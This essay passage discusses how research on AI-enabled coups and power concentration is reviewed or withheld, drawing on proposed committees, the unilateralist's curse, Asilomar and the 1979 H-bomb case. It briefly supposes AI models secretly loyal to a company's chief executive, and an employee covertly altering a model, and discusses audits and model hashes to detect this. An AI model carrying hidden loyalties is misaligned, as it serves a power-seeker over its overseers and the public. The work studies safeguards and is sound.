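Two proposals from 2026 would create more independent committees. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a committee for each decision to withhold research material. It would include the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and at least one outside expert. An organisation could replace the outside expert with its own safety team if the necessary knowledge is confidential, but it would still need a named outside reviewer for claims that a method reduces catastrophic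 risk. Claims used to justify releasing a model or setting policy would require a standing committee that keeps minutes.

The committee would have to identify who could misuse the material and how, estimate the likely harm, and consider whether cuts or controlled access would reduce it. It would then choose a level of disclosure and set a date or condition for reconsidering the restriction. If any of these were missing, that alone would be a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log would list the kinds of material withheld, the level of disclosure, the review date and the members who signed the decision. Anyone could challenge the restriction, the choice of members or a failure to lift the restriction on time. A new committee, with at least half its members new to the case, would then review it.

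Navaie mainly wants to prevent researchers from using safety as an excuse for secrecy. An author who wants to publish everything would never need the committee's permission, so the committee would do little to stop the unilateralist's curse. To stop it, the committee would also have to review proposed releases and would need a rule for split votes, which the proposal lacks. A public log could also reveal too much. Breit avoided mentioning uranium in his subcommittee's title, and an entry such as "weakness in the command of the armed forces" might show a power-seeker where to look. The committee could use broader categories, or delay entries until someone has fixed the weakness.

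Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, address a different problem. Companies often claim that an advanced model is safe enough to release but withhold the evidence. Their proposal for NeurIPS, a major AI conference, has three tiers:

- Authors publish the evidence, so that others can repeat the test.
- Authors show sensitive evidence to a confidential panel, which publishes a statement on how well it supports the claim.
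- Authors who cannot share the evidence even confidentially must weaken the claim, and cannot use it to argue that a model is safe to release.

The confidential panel would have five to seven members serving three-year terms. Academics who had received funding from a leading AI company within the previous two years could not serve. Members would have to step aside from reviewing a paper if they had co-written another with one of its authors within five years, or had a close relative at the organisation that submitted it. Company researchers could advise the panel but not vote. The conference's organisers would assign each paper to a secure institution for review, so authors could not choose the most lenient one.

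Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest a pilot with at most five papers per conference cycle, which they estimate would take 200 to 300 hours of reviewers' time. A similar workload might be manageable for power-concentration research, since few people write detailed analyses. The tiers would need some changes, however, because a company's claim of safety is less convincing when nobody can check the evidence, while a warning about a coup may still be useful if its author leaves out how the coup would work.

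Neither 2026 plan has a record of use. Navaie presents his as a proposal, not a validated method. He tested whether people could apply his scoring system consistently to eight published papers, but not whether a committee would make good decisions.

### When the reviewers are also the subject

AI companies and governments are well placed to review power-concentration analyses, because they know which safeguards exist and can often repair a weakness. But they also have a conflict of interest, because these analyses examine how their own leaders might seize power. A company could block a study because it was embarrassing, or approve one because it would damage a rival, and claim in both cases to be acting for safety. Nobody has documented such a case in the field, so this concern is based on the reviewers' incentives.

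Five of the six members of Breit's subcommittee also served on the federal Uranium Committee formed in June 1940, and the sixth often advised it. These close ties to the government probably mattered little while everyone feared Germany, but they would matter much more if the paper under review described how American officials could abuse their power.

A majority vote limits the influence of one biased reviewer. Suppose one member of a five-person panel always votes against publication while the other four judge honestly. A beneficial analysis with V* = +1 would be rejected 12.1% of the time, compared with 3.1% for an impartial panel. With two such members, it would be rejected 40.4% of the time. If publication required a unanimous vote, one biased member could block every analysis.

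Strict rules on conflicts of interest would help, but they would exclude many of the people who know the subject best. The five-year rule in the NeurIPS proposal would prevent Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar from judging one another's work, and the field has only a few dozen people. The proposal would also allow staff of national AI safety institutes to serve on the panel. They may be suitable judges of a company's safety claims, but not of a study about the government that employs them. Staff from another country's institute would be more independent of the government being studied, but their own government might want to learn about a rival's weaknesses.

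Even a reviewer without a vote learns what is in the draft. If a head of state's adviser reads about an unprotected route to power, withholding the paper later offers little protection. The committee should therefore ask companies and officials factual questions without showing them the analysis. For example, it could ask a company how it checks its models for hidden loyalties without describing the scenario that prompted the question.

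Giving the committee legal force would make its decisions harder to ignore, but a government could then use it to suppress warnings about itself. This would add to the concentration of power that the researchers are trying to prevent. A voluntary committee is safer in this respect, although authors can refuse to take part.

A review committee can give companies and officials a chance to respond without giving them a veto. People who find software flaws often tell the company privately and set a date for publication. The committee could do the same for a weakness that an institution is willing to fix, and keep to the date even if the institution objects. If the person in charge is the likely threat, warning a legislature, a court or another body that can act independently would be safer.

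## Norms of restraint, and the case for publishing against them

A field without a review committee can still have norms that each author applies alone before publishing. Norms take fewer resources than a committee and give nobody the power to censor, but they work only if authors choose to follow them.

### Imagining a vote

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that when people able to publish the same analysis cannot hold a real vote, each should publish only if she judges that most of them would favour doing so. She may still think the majority is wrong, hence the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought".

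If everyone predicts the others' views correctly, the result matches that of a real majority vote. Five people would then release a harmful analysis (V* = −1) 3.1% of the time, compared with 57.8% if each acted on her own estimate. But an author may overestimate how many others agree with her. Bostrom and colleagues expect the rule to help somewhat even then, provided the most optimistic people realise they are unusually optimistic.

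The chance of release depends heavily on that condition. If each person's guess at the group's middle estimate lies halfway between the true middle estimate and her own, the chance rises to about 20%. If she knows nothing about the others' opinions, she has to infer them from her own estimate. When good and harmful analyses are equally common, an estimate above zero makes it likely that most of the others' estimates are above zero too, so she predicts a majority in favour whenever she is in favour herself. She then believes she is deferring to her colleagues but acts as a naive publisher would, and the chance of release returns to 57.8%.

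An author therefore needs some evidence of what the others think. In a field of a few dozen people, she may have heard colleagues discuss what they would leave out of a paper, or know that one of them had the same idea and dropped it. She could list the people who might have written the analysis and note how each would vote, and why. If she can't think of anyone who would vote against her, she is probably projecting her own view onto them. This exercise is inferred from the model, and nobody in the field is known to use it.

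### Releasing the general findings without the detail

Graded release is another norm that an author can follow alone. It helps because people can judge the dangerous part of an analysis separately. Suppose the general findings are worth +1 and the sensitive detail is worth −2, for a total of −1. If five naive publishers must choose between releasing everything and releasing nothing, at least one releases everything 57.8% of the time, for an average loss of 0.58 units. If they judge the two parts separately, with the same typical error each time, the general findings almost always appear and the detail appears only 10.9% of the time, for an average gain of 0.78 units. The benefit disappears if the general findings are useless without the detail, or if a reader can easily work out the detail from them.

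Experts in the neighbouring field of AI risk modelling favour an arrangement similar to the three tiers proposed for NeurIPS. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed models that trace how an AI system could lead to harm and estimate how likely that is. Participants supported sharing general insights widely, but sharing detailed scenarios and numerical estimates only with trusted technical bodies. Some wanted the level of detail to depend on each recipient's security clearance or legal mandate.

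The workshop covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI, and some of its suggestions would need to change for studies of political power. Participants thought the structure of a risk model was often more useful to share than its numbers, partly because the numbers may be more sensitive. But a study of AI-enabled coups may contain hardly any numbers, and its most sensitive part could be the structure, such as which safeguards depend on which others. Security clearance is also a poor test of who should read such a study, because the government that grants the clearance may be its subject.

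Participants also raised the risk that someone who reveals a danger before it is fixed may face legal action or damage to their reputation. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend "safe harbor" protections for people who report in good faith. Authors in this field might need such protection more than most, since the people they warn about could have lawyers and hold public office.

### Choosing what to work on

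The advice from 80,000 Hours applies earlier, when a researcher is still choosing a project. Someone who lacks good judgment about how this work could backfire, or has nobody with good judgment to give feedback, should probably work on something else. In the model, following this advice would reduce both the number of people able to publish and their typical error. People with poor judgment may be the least likely to notice it, so the advice probably works better when colleagues and funders give it than when researchers apply it to themselves.

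80,000 Hours also recommends less adversarial language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs". Davidson broadly agrees. He suggested on the AXRP podcast that people could often talk about checks and balances, the rule of law and "democratic robustness" instead of about preventing a coup by a head of state.

Davidson and 80,000 Hours seem to disagree more about what researchers should study. 80,000 Hours prefers work on mitigations, such as transparency rules and audits of AI models, because power-seekers would find such work harder to misuse than detailed threat modelling. But Davidson told AXRP in August 2025 that he wanted "more detailed threat modeling".

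He argues that researchers don't yet know which steps in the feared scenarios are difficult, and so can't tell where safeguards would do the most good. For example, he wants research on who has legal authority over buying military AI systems and who would have a say in their design. He also wants technical research on when a defender can reliably detect a secret loyalty that someone has deliberately hidden, so that companies can make their training processes secure enough.

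One exchange in the interview is a small example of how thinking like an adversary improves a safeguard. Davidson proposed that AI companies deposit copies of their models for later testing. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that a company might deposit a different model from the one it was running. Davidson answered that a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, would reveal the switch, and Filan suggested that computer chips could check which model was running. They found the gap and a way to close it within a minute or two, and the exchange seems unlikely to have helped anyone who wants power.

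The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Davidson was talking about which research to do and did not say that all of it should be public, while 80,000 Hours recommends auditing models for secret loyalties, which requires some idea of how a secret loyalty might work. The remaining dispute is over how much of the threat people must see before they will support a safeguard. An AI company can adopt a new audit after a private briefing, but a legislature usually has to debate its reasons in public and may not act on a danger that nobody will describe. A sensible compromise would be to do the threat modelling, publish the safeguard with as much of the threat as its supporters need to know, and hold back the rest at least until the safeguard is in place.

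### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists once followed a much stricter norm than any of these. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from a tumour-causing monkey virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor, worried that bacteria carrying tumour genes might infect people. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted colleagues and put the next step on hold. In 1973 other scientists described a far easier way of combining DNA, so a handful of laboratories no longer controlled the decision.

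In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to suspend certain recombinant DNA experiments until a conference could assess the dangers. The US National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Many scientists protested, and no authority enforced it. Yet everyone complied, according to *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) by Berg and Singer, who helped to organise the conference. The conference, held at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, recommended resuming the research under strict safety rules. The National Institutes of Health later backed its own guidelines with the threat of withholding grants, but the moratorium had relied on persuasion and social pressure.

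Time's *DOOMSDAY* compared the biologists' appeal to the physicists' attempt in 1939 to stop publishing atomic data. The physicists had relied on private letters and cables, whereas the biologists published their appeal in *Science* and *Nature*, signed by leading researchers. The biologists also asked for less than the physicists had. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) reports that they limited the list of experiments partly so that others would accept it.

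Grace also collected the conditions that participants and observers thought had helped. The table compares the main ones with research on power concentration. The last row and the right-hand column are inferences.

| Condition in 1974–75 | Research on power concentration |
|---|---|
| Small field | Present, with a few dozen people |
| Support from funders | Possible, but authors can work without grants |
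| Little commercial pressure | Partly present, since the studies earn little but AI companies have a great deal at stake |
| Fear of regulation and lawsuits | Largely absent, and government control would be dangerous in itself |
| Scientific question | Mostly absent, because people also disagree about politics |
| Short pause with a clear end | Possible for a single paper, but no experiment could show that it had become safe |

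The political nature of the subject is probably the greatest obstacle to an agreement like Asilomar's. Two of the organisers, Berg and David Baltimore, credited much of Asilomar's success to its focus on scientific questions. They kept military uses and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda, and most arguments about AI-enabled coups resemble those excluded topics. Grace notes, however, that such a conference might suit a borderline question, such as whether to publish potentially dangerous research. Researchers on power concentration might agree on a narrow question, such as whether a well-informed reader would learn anything new from a passage.

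They would also find it harder to announce what they had agreed on. Berg's committee could name the experiments it wanted to stop because it mainly feared accidents, but a public list of forbidden topics would have the same drawback as a public log of withheld papers.

The moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments is good evidence that scientists can restrain themselves, but not that restraint prevents disasters. Berg and Singer wrote that researchers had since carried out millions of these experiments without any documented harm to public health. The pause delayed research only briefly, and the National Library of Medicine credits the scientists' caution with reassuring the public. Delaying a warning about a coup could do much more harm.

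The norm also restrained only people who wanted to comply. Cobb (2025) points out in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and that members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had quietly applied for a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked self-serving if the patent application had come out in time. A norm among researchers on power concentration would likewise restrain people who want to prevent a coup but not those planning one.

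According to Grace, several of the scientists noticed that people thought their own experiments were safe while agreeing that others' might not be. Pollack said he would probably have rationalised his worries away if his own work had been at stake. An author who has spent a year on a study of coups may have the same bias when she estimates the value of publishing it, which is a reason to seek outside feedback.

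### Ellsberg and the case for acting alone

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour their principle of conformity, because much of what people now regard as progress began with dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Their main example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government study of the Vietnam War. Most of those with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them would do no good. If Ellsberg had deferred to an imagined vote among them, he would have kept the papers secret.

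*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, takes the objection much further. It notes that the 2013 version of the paper acknowledged that conformity might have required Galileo to obey the Catholic Church, a passage missing from the 2016 version. It also cites Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Ignaz Semmelweis as people who did good by acting alone. The post argues that people already have many reasons to conform, such as loyalty to friends and the fear of losing a promotion or going to prison, and that a principle of conformity would add another obstacle to progress. It also argues that in areas such as weapons technology, people already understand the dangers, and well-meaning individuals acting alone contribute little to them. On this view, anyone who wants to stop a publication should point to a specific harm instead of invoking the curse.

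Some of these examples do not fit the model, which assumes that everyone wants the same outcome. Tubman led people out of slavery and Schindler saved Jews from the Nazis, so both were resisting people with opposite aims. One commenter on the post raises a similar objection to the Pentagon Papers example, because most of those who kept quiet had been involved in what the papers revealed. Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, fits better, since his colleagues also wanted their patients to live. But an author cannot take back a publication the way a hospital could stop a trial of handwashing if it did harm.

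The mismatch strengthens the objection in this field, because the people best placed to expose a seizure of power may be taking part in it. Suppose five people at an AI company know that its models are secretly loyal to the chief executive, and three of them helped arrange it. A vote among the five would favour silence. Deferring to established authorities could be just as bad. Bostrom and colleagues suggest following existing laws and customs where these would lift the curse, but admit that this may mean deferring to "biased procedures or agents". Officials who were gathering power could also accuse their critics of recklessly spreading an information hazard.

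Following an imagined majority is especially risky during a coup. In Singh's account, some soldiers go along with a coup because they wrongly think the others support it. Someone has to dissent publicly before the others can discover that they all oppose it.

Automation could make individual dissent even more valuable. The curse grows with the number of people who can act alone. If AI systems replace most of a government's or company's staff, few people may be left who could reveal what its leaders are doing, and the greater danger would then be that none of them does.

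### How well the replies work

Bostrom and colleagues reply first that people may remember the dissidents who were right and forget those who were wrong, since successes may have been more dramatic but less common than failures. This is a fair warning against arguing from a list of heroes, but they offer it only as a possibility. Memory is also selective in the other direction, because people can't remember useful warnings that were withheld. Nobody has counted the successes and failures of acting alone, so the historical record doesn't settle the matter.

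They reply next that a wider group could vote. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote that included outsiders, many of them might have favored releasing the papers. This works well for evidence of wrongdoing, because the public is the group that officials have deceived. It works less well for a detailed study of how a safeguard could fail, since most citizens might want to know that the weakness exists without wanting its details published. An author who imagines an electorate of millions can also easily assume that everyone agrees with her, and she would then be a naive publisher again.

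A large majority is also weak evidence if its members all follow the same authority. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* gives the example of a population in which 90% of people take their opinions from one guru. The other 10% follow many different teachers and still agree that the guru is wrong, so their view may be better evidence. In a field where most people read the same few authors, an imagined vote might only reflect those authors' opinions. The commenter advises people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". This is harder for researchers than for most people, because they share their thinking by publishing, which is the act in dispute.

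The most convincing reply is that other pressures already discourage dissent. Bostrom and colleagues accept that, if those pressures are strong, the curse may have done good by offsetting them, and conformity could make matters worse. They claim only that people should conform where the curse is stronger than those pressures. They think this may now be true of science, which rewards originality and being first.

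Suppose, in the model, that each of five employees could reveal information that would benefit the public (V* = +1). If they ignored the danger to themselves, all five would stay silent in only about one in 10,000 cases. But if fear of dismissal or prosecution means that each speaks only when her estimate is above 2, all five stay silent in 42.2% of cases. With that threshold, the curse almost disappears, since at least one of them would reveal harmful information (V* = −1) in just 0.7% of cases. A norm of restraint that raised the threshold to 3 would keep the beneficial information secret in 89.1% of cases and prevent hardly any harm.

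An independent researcher who posts a study of AI-enabled coups faces much weaker pressure, and may gain readers and a reputation. Restraint therefore makes most sense for detailed studies by outsiders, and least sense for insiders with evidence of an actual plot. Davidson told AXRP that he supports whistleblowing, but he was uneasy when Filan asked whether an employee might secretly alter a model so that it would refuse to help with a coup. He thought this too similar to planting a secret loyalty. Hiding the change prevents other people from checking whether the employee is right, which they could do if she spoke openly.

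The forum post's requirement that objectors name specific harms is harder to accept as a general rule. The physicists who described the first step towards plutonium in 1940 had not seen the danger, and only someone who has seen a danger can object to it specifically. The requirement is still a useful test of requests for silence. Anyone who asks an author to hold back should be able to tell her, at least in private, which readers would learn something dangerous and what they could do with it. If a company or government that features in the analysis can offer only a general appeal to caution, she has good reason to seek a more independent opinion.

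## Why coordination is hard in an open research community

Consultation, shared review and norms of restraint affect only the people who take part in them. When anyone can post an analysis online, a few people who don't take part can undo much of what the others achieve.

### When most researchers join but a few do not

Suppose 27 of 30 researchers join a scheme that always blocks analyses with V* = −1. The other three are naive publishers with the usual typical error, so each has a probability p = 15.9% of releasing such an analysis. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − (1 − p)^3, or 40.4%. If only one researcher stays outside the scheme, the chance falls to 15.9%.

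That is much better than the 99.4% chance when all thirty decide alone, but most of the improvement comes from the last people to join. When twenty have joined, the chance is still 82.2%. Early members therefore give up their freedom to publish but prevent little unless nearly everyone else joins.

The true figures are probably higher, because the people who refuse are unlikely to be typical. People who think analyses of power concentration nearly always do good have the least reason to accept limits on publishing them. The table shows the chance of release if outsiders overrate the value of publication by half a typical error or a whole one.

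| People outside the scheme | No bias | Half a unit too favourable | One unit too favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 40.4% | 66.9% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 84.2% | 96.9% |
| 10 | 82.2% | 97.5% | 99.9% |

Shared errors would lower these figures somewhat. But a scheme that members can leave whenever they disagree may achieve nothing. If the three people who ignore it are the three who rate the analysis most highly, the chance of release is 99.4% again. Members would have to commit before they knew which analysis was at stake.

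Refusals may also be more common in this field than in others, because people who worry about concentrated power tend to distrust secrecy. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski objects that a handful of companies are coming to decide which parts of AI the rest of society can see, and writes that "safety is not secrecy." His subject is access to AI models and computing power, and he does not discuss studies of coups, but an author who shared his views might see a committee that withholds research on power as another case of the same problem.

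### How many people could publish

The field has roughly thirty people, but outsiders could write a similar analysis without having heard of any of them. A political scientist who studies coups, a constitutional lawyer, a journalist with sources at an AI company or a hobbyist with time to read could do it from public material, and nobody has a list of these people.

AI models are probably increasing the number of people who can write such analyses, since they can do much of the reading and drafting. The Decoder reports that the preprint server arXiv received a flood of review articles and position papers in computer science, many of them AI-generated. arXiv now takes such papers only if a journal or conference has already accepted them. Ars Technica (2026) reported in May that the server would also ban people for a year if they submitted inappropriate AI-generated content. Much of this material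 is poor, so it is better evidence of how easily people can now produce a paper than of how often AI helps them find a dangerous idea.

Growth in the number of possible authors matters even if today's researchers all cooperate. Suppose they keep a harmful analysis (V* = −1) private, but each year one newcomer works it out and decides alone whether to publish it. The analysis will then appear after about six years on average, or about two and a half years with three such newcomers a year.

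### What preprint servers check

Preprint servers screen submissions, but mostly for problems other than potential misuse. The *Moderation Policy* of SocArXiv, a server for the social sciences, bans people who submit work under false identities and allows work only in languages its moderators can read. A study of how a coup might succeed would pass both checks if it was submitted under a real name and in one of those languages. arXiv's rule on position papers might stop some analyses of AI-enabled coups, but only because no journal or conference had accepted them yet. Once arXiv has announced a paper, it treats the paper as part of the permanent record and rarely removes it.

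Biology has gone further in screening papers. According to bioRxiv (2022), its staff first check for problems such as plagiarism and photographs of patients, and volunteer scientists then examine the paper. The forum post *Biosecurity dual use screening project proposal* quotes Richard Sever, a founder of the server, as saying that screening for research that people could misuse "already happens to an extent". The post also points out that an author may upload a hazardous paper without realising that it could do harm. Nobody seems to have known how common such papers were. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) screened about 52,000 bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025 for *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, which they described as the first systematic analysis of its kind.

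Screening for political hazards would be harder. A biologist can look for particular microbes and methods, but there is no comparable list of ways to gain power. Many authors would also reasonably distrust a moderator who rejected papers about abuses of government. Authors could avoid moderators, too, as Konwinski did by posting his essay on his own website and Twitter.

### Credit and invisible silence

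Bostrom and colleagues observe that science rewards being first, which gives researchers a personal reason to publish quickly. An author who holds back while someone else publishes loses the credit without preventing the release, which was one of Joliot's worries in 1939. In the model, credit has the same effect as optimism. If three outsiders each value credit at half a typical error, they publish whenever their estimate is above −0.5, and the chance that at least one releases a harmful analysis rises from 40.4% to 66.9%.

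When an author decides not to publish an analysis, other researchers can't see that decision. A newcomer who finds nothing in print about her idea can't tell whether she is the first to have it or the tenth, and this should affect whether she publishes. Suppose good analyses (worth +1) and harmful ones (worth −1) are equally common, and she estimates the value of hers at +1. On that evidence alone, the odds are about seven to one that publishing would do good. If she learned that two other people had independently judged the same idea harmful and withheld it, the odds would be nearly four to one that publishing would do harm.

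A researcher could check a public list to see which topics others have withheld, but the list would also guide power-seekers, and it might attract people who regard a secret as a challenge, as happened in 1979.

### The hydrogen bomb article of 1979

Howard Morland, the freelance writer who worked out the hydrogen bomb's mechanism for *The Progressive*, had taken only a few science courses at university and had no access to secret documents. He campaigned against nuclear weapons and recalls wanting a model bomb to illustrate his lectures (Morland, 2005). In January 1978 he asked a physics seminar in Alabama whether anyone knew the secret, and a student gave him part of an answer. He compared articles in two encyclopedias and interviewed five well-known experts, each of whom either didn't know the secret or didn't want to help.

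The magazine then gave him $500 for travel, and he took public tours of six of the seven factories that made the bomb's parts. His first designs were wrong. In November a veteran of the wartime bomb project made a passing remark about one of the encyclopedia drawings, and Morland saw how the parts might fit together. By December he had a drawing ready for publication.

Samuel Day, the managing editor, sent drafts to reviewers, and a copy reached George Rathjens, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For years, Rathjens had challenged his students to work out the secret, and none had managed it. He urged the editors not to publish, and when they dismissed the idea, he sent the draft to the government. In late February 1979, the magazine also asked the Department of Energy to check the article's technical accuracy. Officials replied that parts were secret by law and offered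 to help rewrite them so the rest could appear. The editors said they would publish unless a court stopped them, and on 8 March the government sued.

Judge Robert Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide. But he found that it contained vital ideas not in the public realm and could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. The defendants listed public sources for much of it, and he replied that picking out the relevant facts had taken considerable skill. Others argued that more countries would get the bomb sooner or later, but he answered that "time itself may be very important". He saw no reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy.

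Warren also proposed a compromise in which two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer would have ten days to help the parties agree on cuts. According to the press report *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, his last-minute plea for voluntary censorship failed. He then barred the magazine from publishing the technical parts, although he thought "many wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals" could hold opposite opinions on the question.

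Other people kept looking for the secret. In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a government weapons report on an open shelf in the library at Los Alamos and sent copies to newspapers. A group of government scientists complained to a senator that the government's own court statements had in effect confirmed Morland's design. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but a student newspaper at Berkeley printed it anyway. That June the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, described "a rash of awkward and embarrassing disclosures" in a recording by Minnesota's public radio network (MPR, 1979).

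*Wrestling with Leviathan*, the magazine's own account of the case, mentions nuclear "hobbyists" who were determined to prove that the hydrogen bomb's design was no secret. One of them, Charles Hansen, a Californian computer programmer, had run a contest to design such a bomb, to be won by the first person whose design the government classified. In August he described his own design in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. He had worked it out from public sources without seeing Morland's article.

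On 15 September the government obtained a court order to stop the Berkeley newspaper from printing Hansen's letter. The next day another newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed it in a special edition. Time's *Printing atomic "secrets"* put the *Press Connection*'s circulation at 11,398.

The government dropped its cases on 17 September. A government spokesman explained in The Daily Collegian's *Government drops nuclear secrets suit* (1979) that Hansen's letter had revealed the three ideas the government was trying to protect, so it had no reason to keep litigating. Administration sources called the letter more accurate than Morland's article, though Morland found obvious errors in the letter. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

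Nobody listing the people who could reveal the secret would have thought of Morland or Hansen. Rathjens's students must have looked better qualified, and they had failed. A list of likely authors would be even less reliable today, because current AI models can supply some of the skill Warren considered so important. They can search scattered sources and identify which facts belong together.

The attempt to suppress the article also made the problem worse. *The Progressive* sold about 40,000 copies, according to Time's *Explosion over data in "The H-Bomb Secret"*, but the lawsuit made the article's contents national news and showed that officials took the design seriously. Hansen drew on newspaper coverage of the Los Alamos report, which the researcher had found because of the case. The case even helped Morland correct several mistakes, which he did using press articles, an anonymous letter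 and court documents. He printed the corrections a month after the article.

A voluntary scheme would not provoke people in quite the same way as the government's legal action against Morland's editors, who wanted a public fight. Quiet requests sometimes work. In 1950 *Scientific American* reluctantly agreed to change an article by the physicist Hans Bethe on the hydrogen bomb, and burned 3,000 copies it had already printed. Experts also dispute whether any other country has built a hydrogen bomb since 1979, so it is unclear how much harm Morland's article did. But the case is a strong argument against publicly denouncing an outsider's analysis, because power-seekers could take the denunciation as a sign that the analysis is worth reading.

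### Partial remedies

A confidential contact for power-concentration research could keep a private register of analyses that researchers have withheld. Computer security already has organisations that manage the disclosure of dangerous information, as Whittlestone and Ovadya point out. A newcomer would describe her idea to the contact in outline, and the contact would tell her whether anyone had withheld something similar. If those researchers agreed, the contact would also introduce her to them. If this persuaded two of the three outsiders to join the scheme, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 40.4% to 15.9%.

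The register would be dangerous if it leaked, so it should contain only short, vague descriptions. The contact's replies could also give information away, as the government's court statements did when they confirmed Morland's design. A power-seeker who posed as a researcher could learn which of his ideas experts feared, so the contact should check who is asking before revealing a match. No such service is known to exist in this field, and it would help only with authors who knew about it and chose to use it.

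Funders can reach authors before they have written anything. Bostrom and colleagues cite a 2005 policy by three British funders of biology and medicine on the risk that research they funded would be misused. Funders of power-concentration research could address the same risk by requiring grantees to consult others before publishing. They could also count withheld work in an author's favour when she applies for her next grant, which would reduce the pressure to publish first. An author can protect her own claim to priority by publishing a hash of the withheld text, so that she can later prove she had written it by that date.

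But Morland's $500 shows how little money this kind of work needs, and funders can't restrain someone who never applies to them. The field also has few funders, and if each could forbid its grantees to publish, together they would control much of the research on concentrated power. It would be safer to require grantees to consult their funders before publishing but leave the decision to the grantees.

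Agreements among the few institutes with the widest reach may achieve more, because the effect of an analysis depends partly on who publishes it. If an obscure post does a tenth of the harm of an institute's report, three outsiders cause an expected loss of 0.04 units instead of 0.40. Such agreements would help less if the most dangerous readers search obscure sites carefully, as a government's staff might.

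Biology again offers precedents. Bostrom and colleagues report that a group of journals agreed in 2003 to look out for papers that people could easily misuse and to seek outside advice on them. Laboratory Equipment's *Biosecurity in the Age of Open Science* describes a proposal from two Oxford researchers that relies on there being few prominent preprint servers. If one server flagged a worrying paper, the others could agree not to post it until it had passed peer review.

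The main institutes and forums in this field could similarly agree not to host or promote a sensitive passage until an independent reader had reviewed it. They should keep the agreement narrow, since a few institutes that jointly decided which ideas about power to publicize would deserve suspicion. The agreement would also fail if journalists picked up the passage.

### Why delay and less detail are easier to achieve

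Permanent silence fails as soon as one outsider publishes, but a delay needs to last only until someone has fixed the weakness. Suppose again that one newcomer a year works out a harmful analysis and decides alone whether to publish it. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 82.2% within ten years but 29.2% within two, which might be long enough to put a safeguard in place. Whittlestone and Ovadya similarly argue that delaying the release of AI research can give people time to build defences, even if another group is likely to release the same work eventually. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 gained several months this way, despite the replications.

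An agreement to delay publication is also easier to accept than an agreement not to publish. An author who expects to publish in six months can wait without deciding that her work is harmful, and she keeps most of the credit. Researchers who are optimistic about the effects of publishing are therefore more likely to join.

Leaving out detail has a similar advantage, because the author can still warn the public. It also gives outsiders less reason to publish the rest, because the author already has the credit for the main idea. In the earlier example, the general findings are worth +1 and the sensitive detail is worth −2. If three outsiders judge the analysis as a whole, the chance that at least one releases it is 40.4%. If the general findings are already public and the outsiders judge only the detail, the chance that at least one publishes it is 6.7%.

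*The Progressive* refused a compromise of this kind, partly because Morland and his editors wanted to challenge the law that let officials declare his own work secret. Some authors who study concentrated power will feel the same, especially if a government or an AI company makes the request. They may be more willing to listen to another researcher who explains the danger privately, asks for a few months' delay and has no power to force them.
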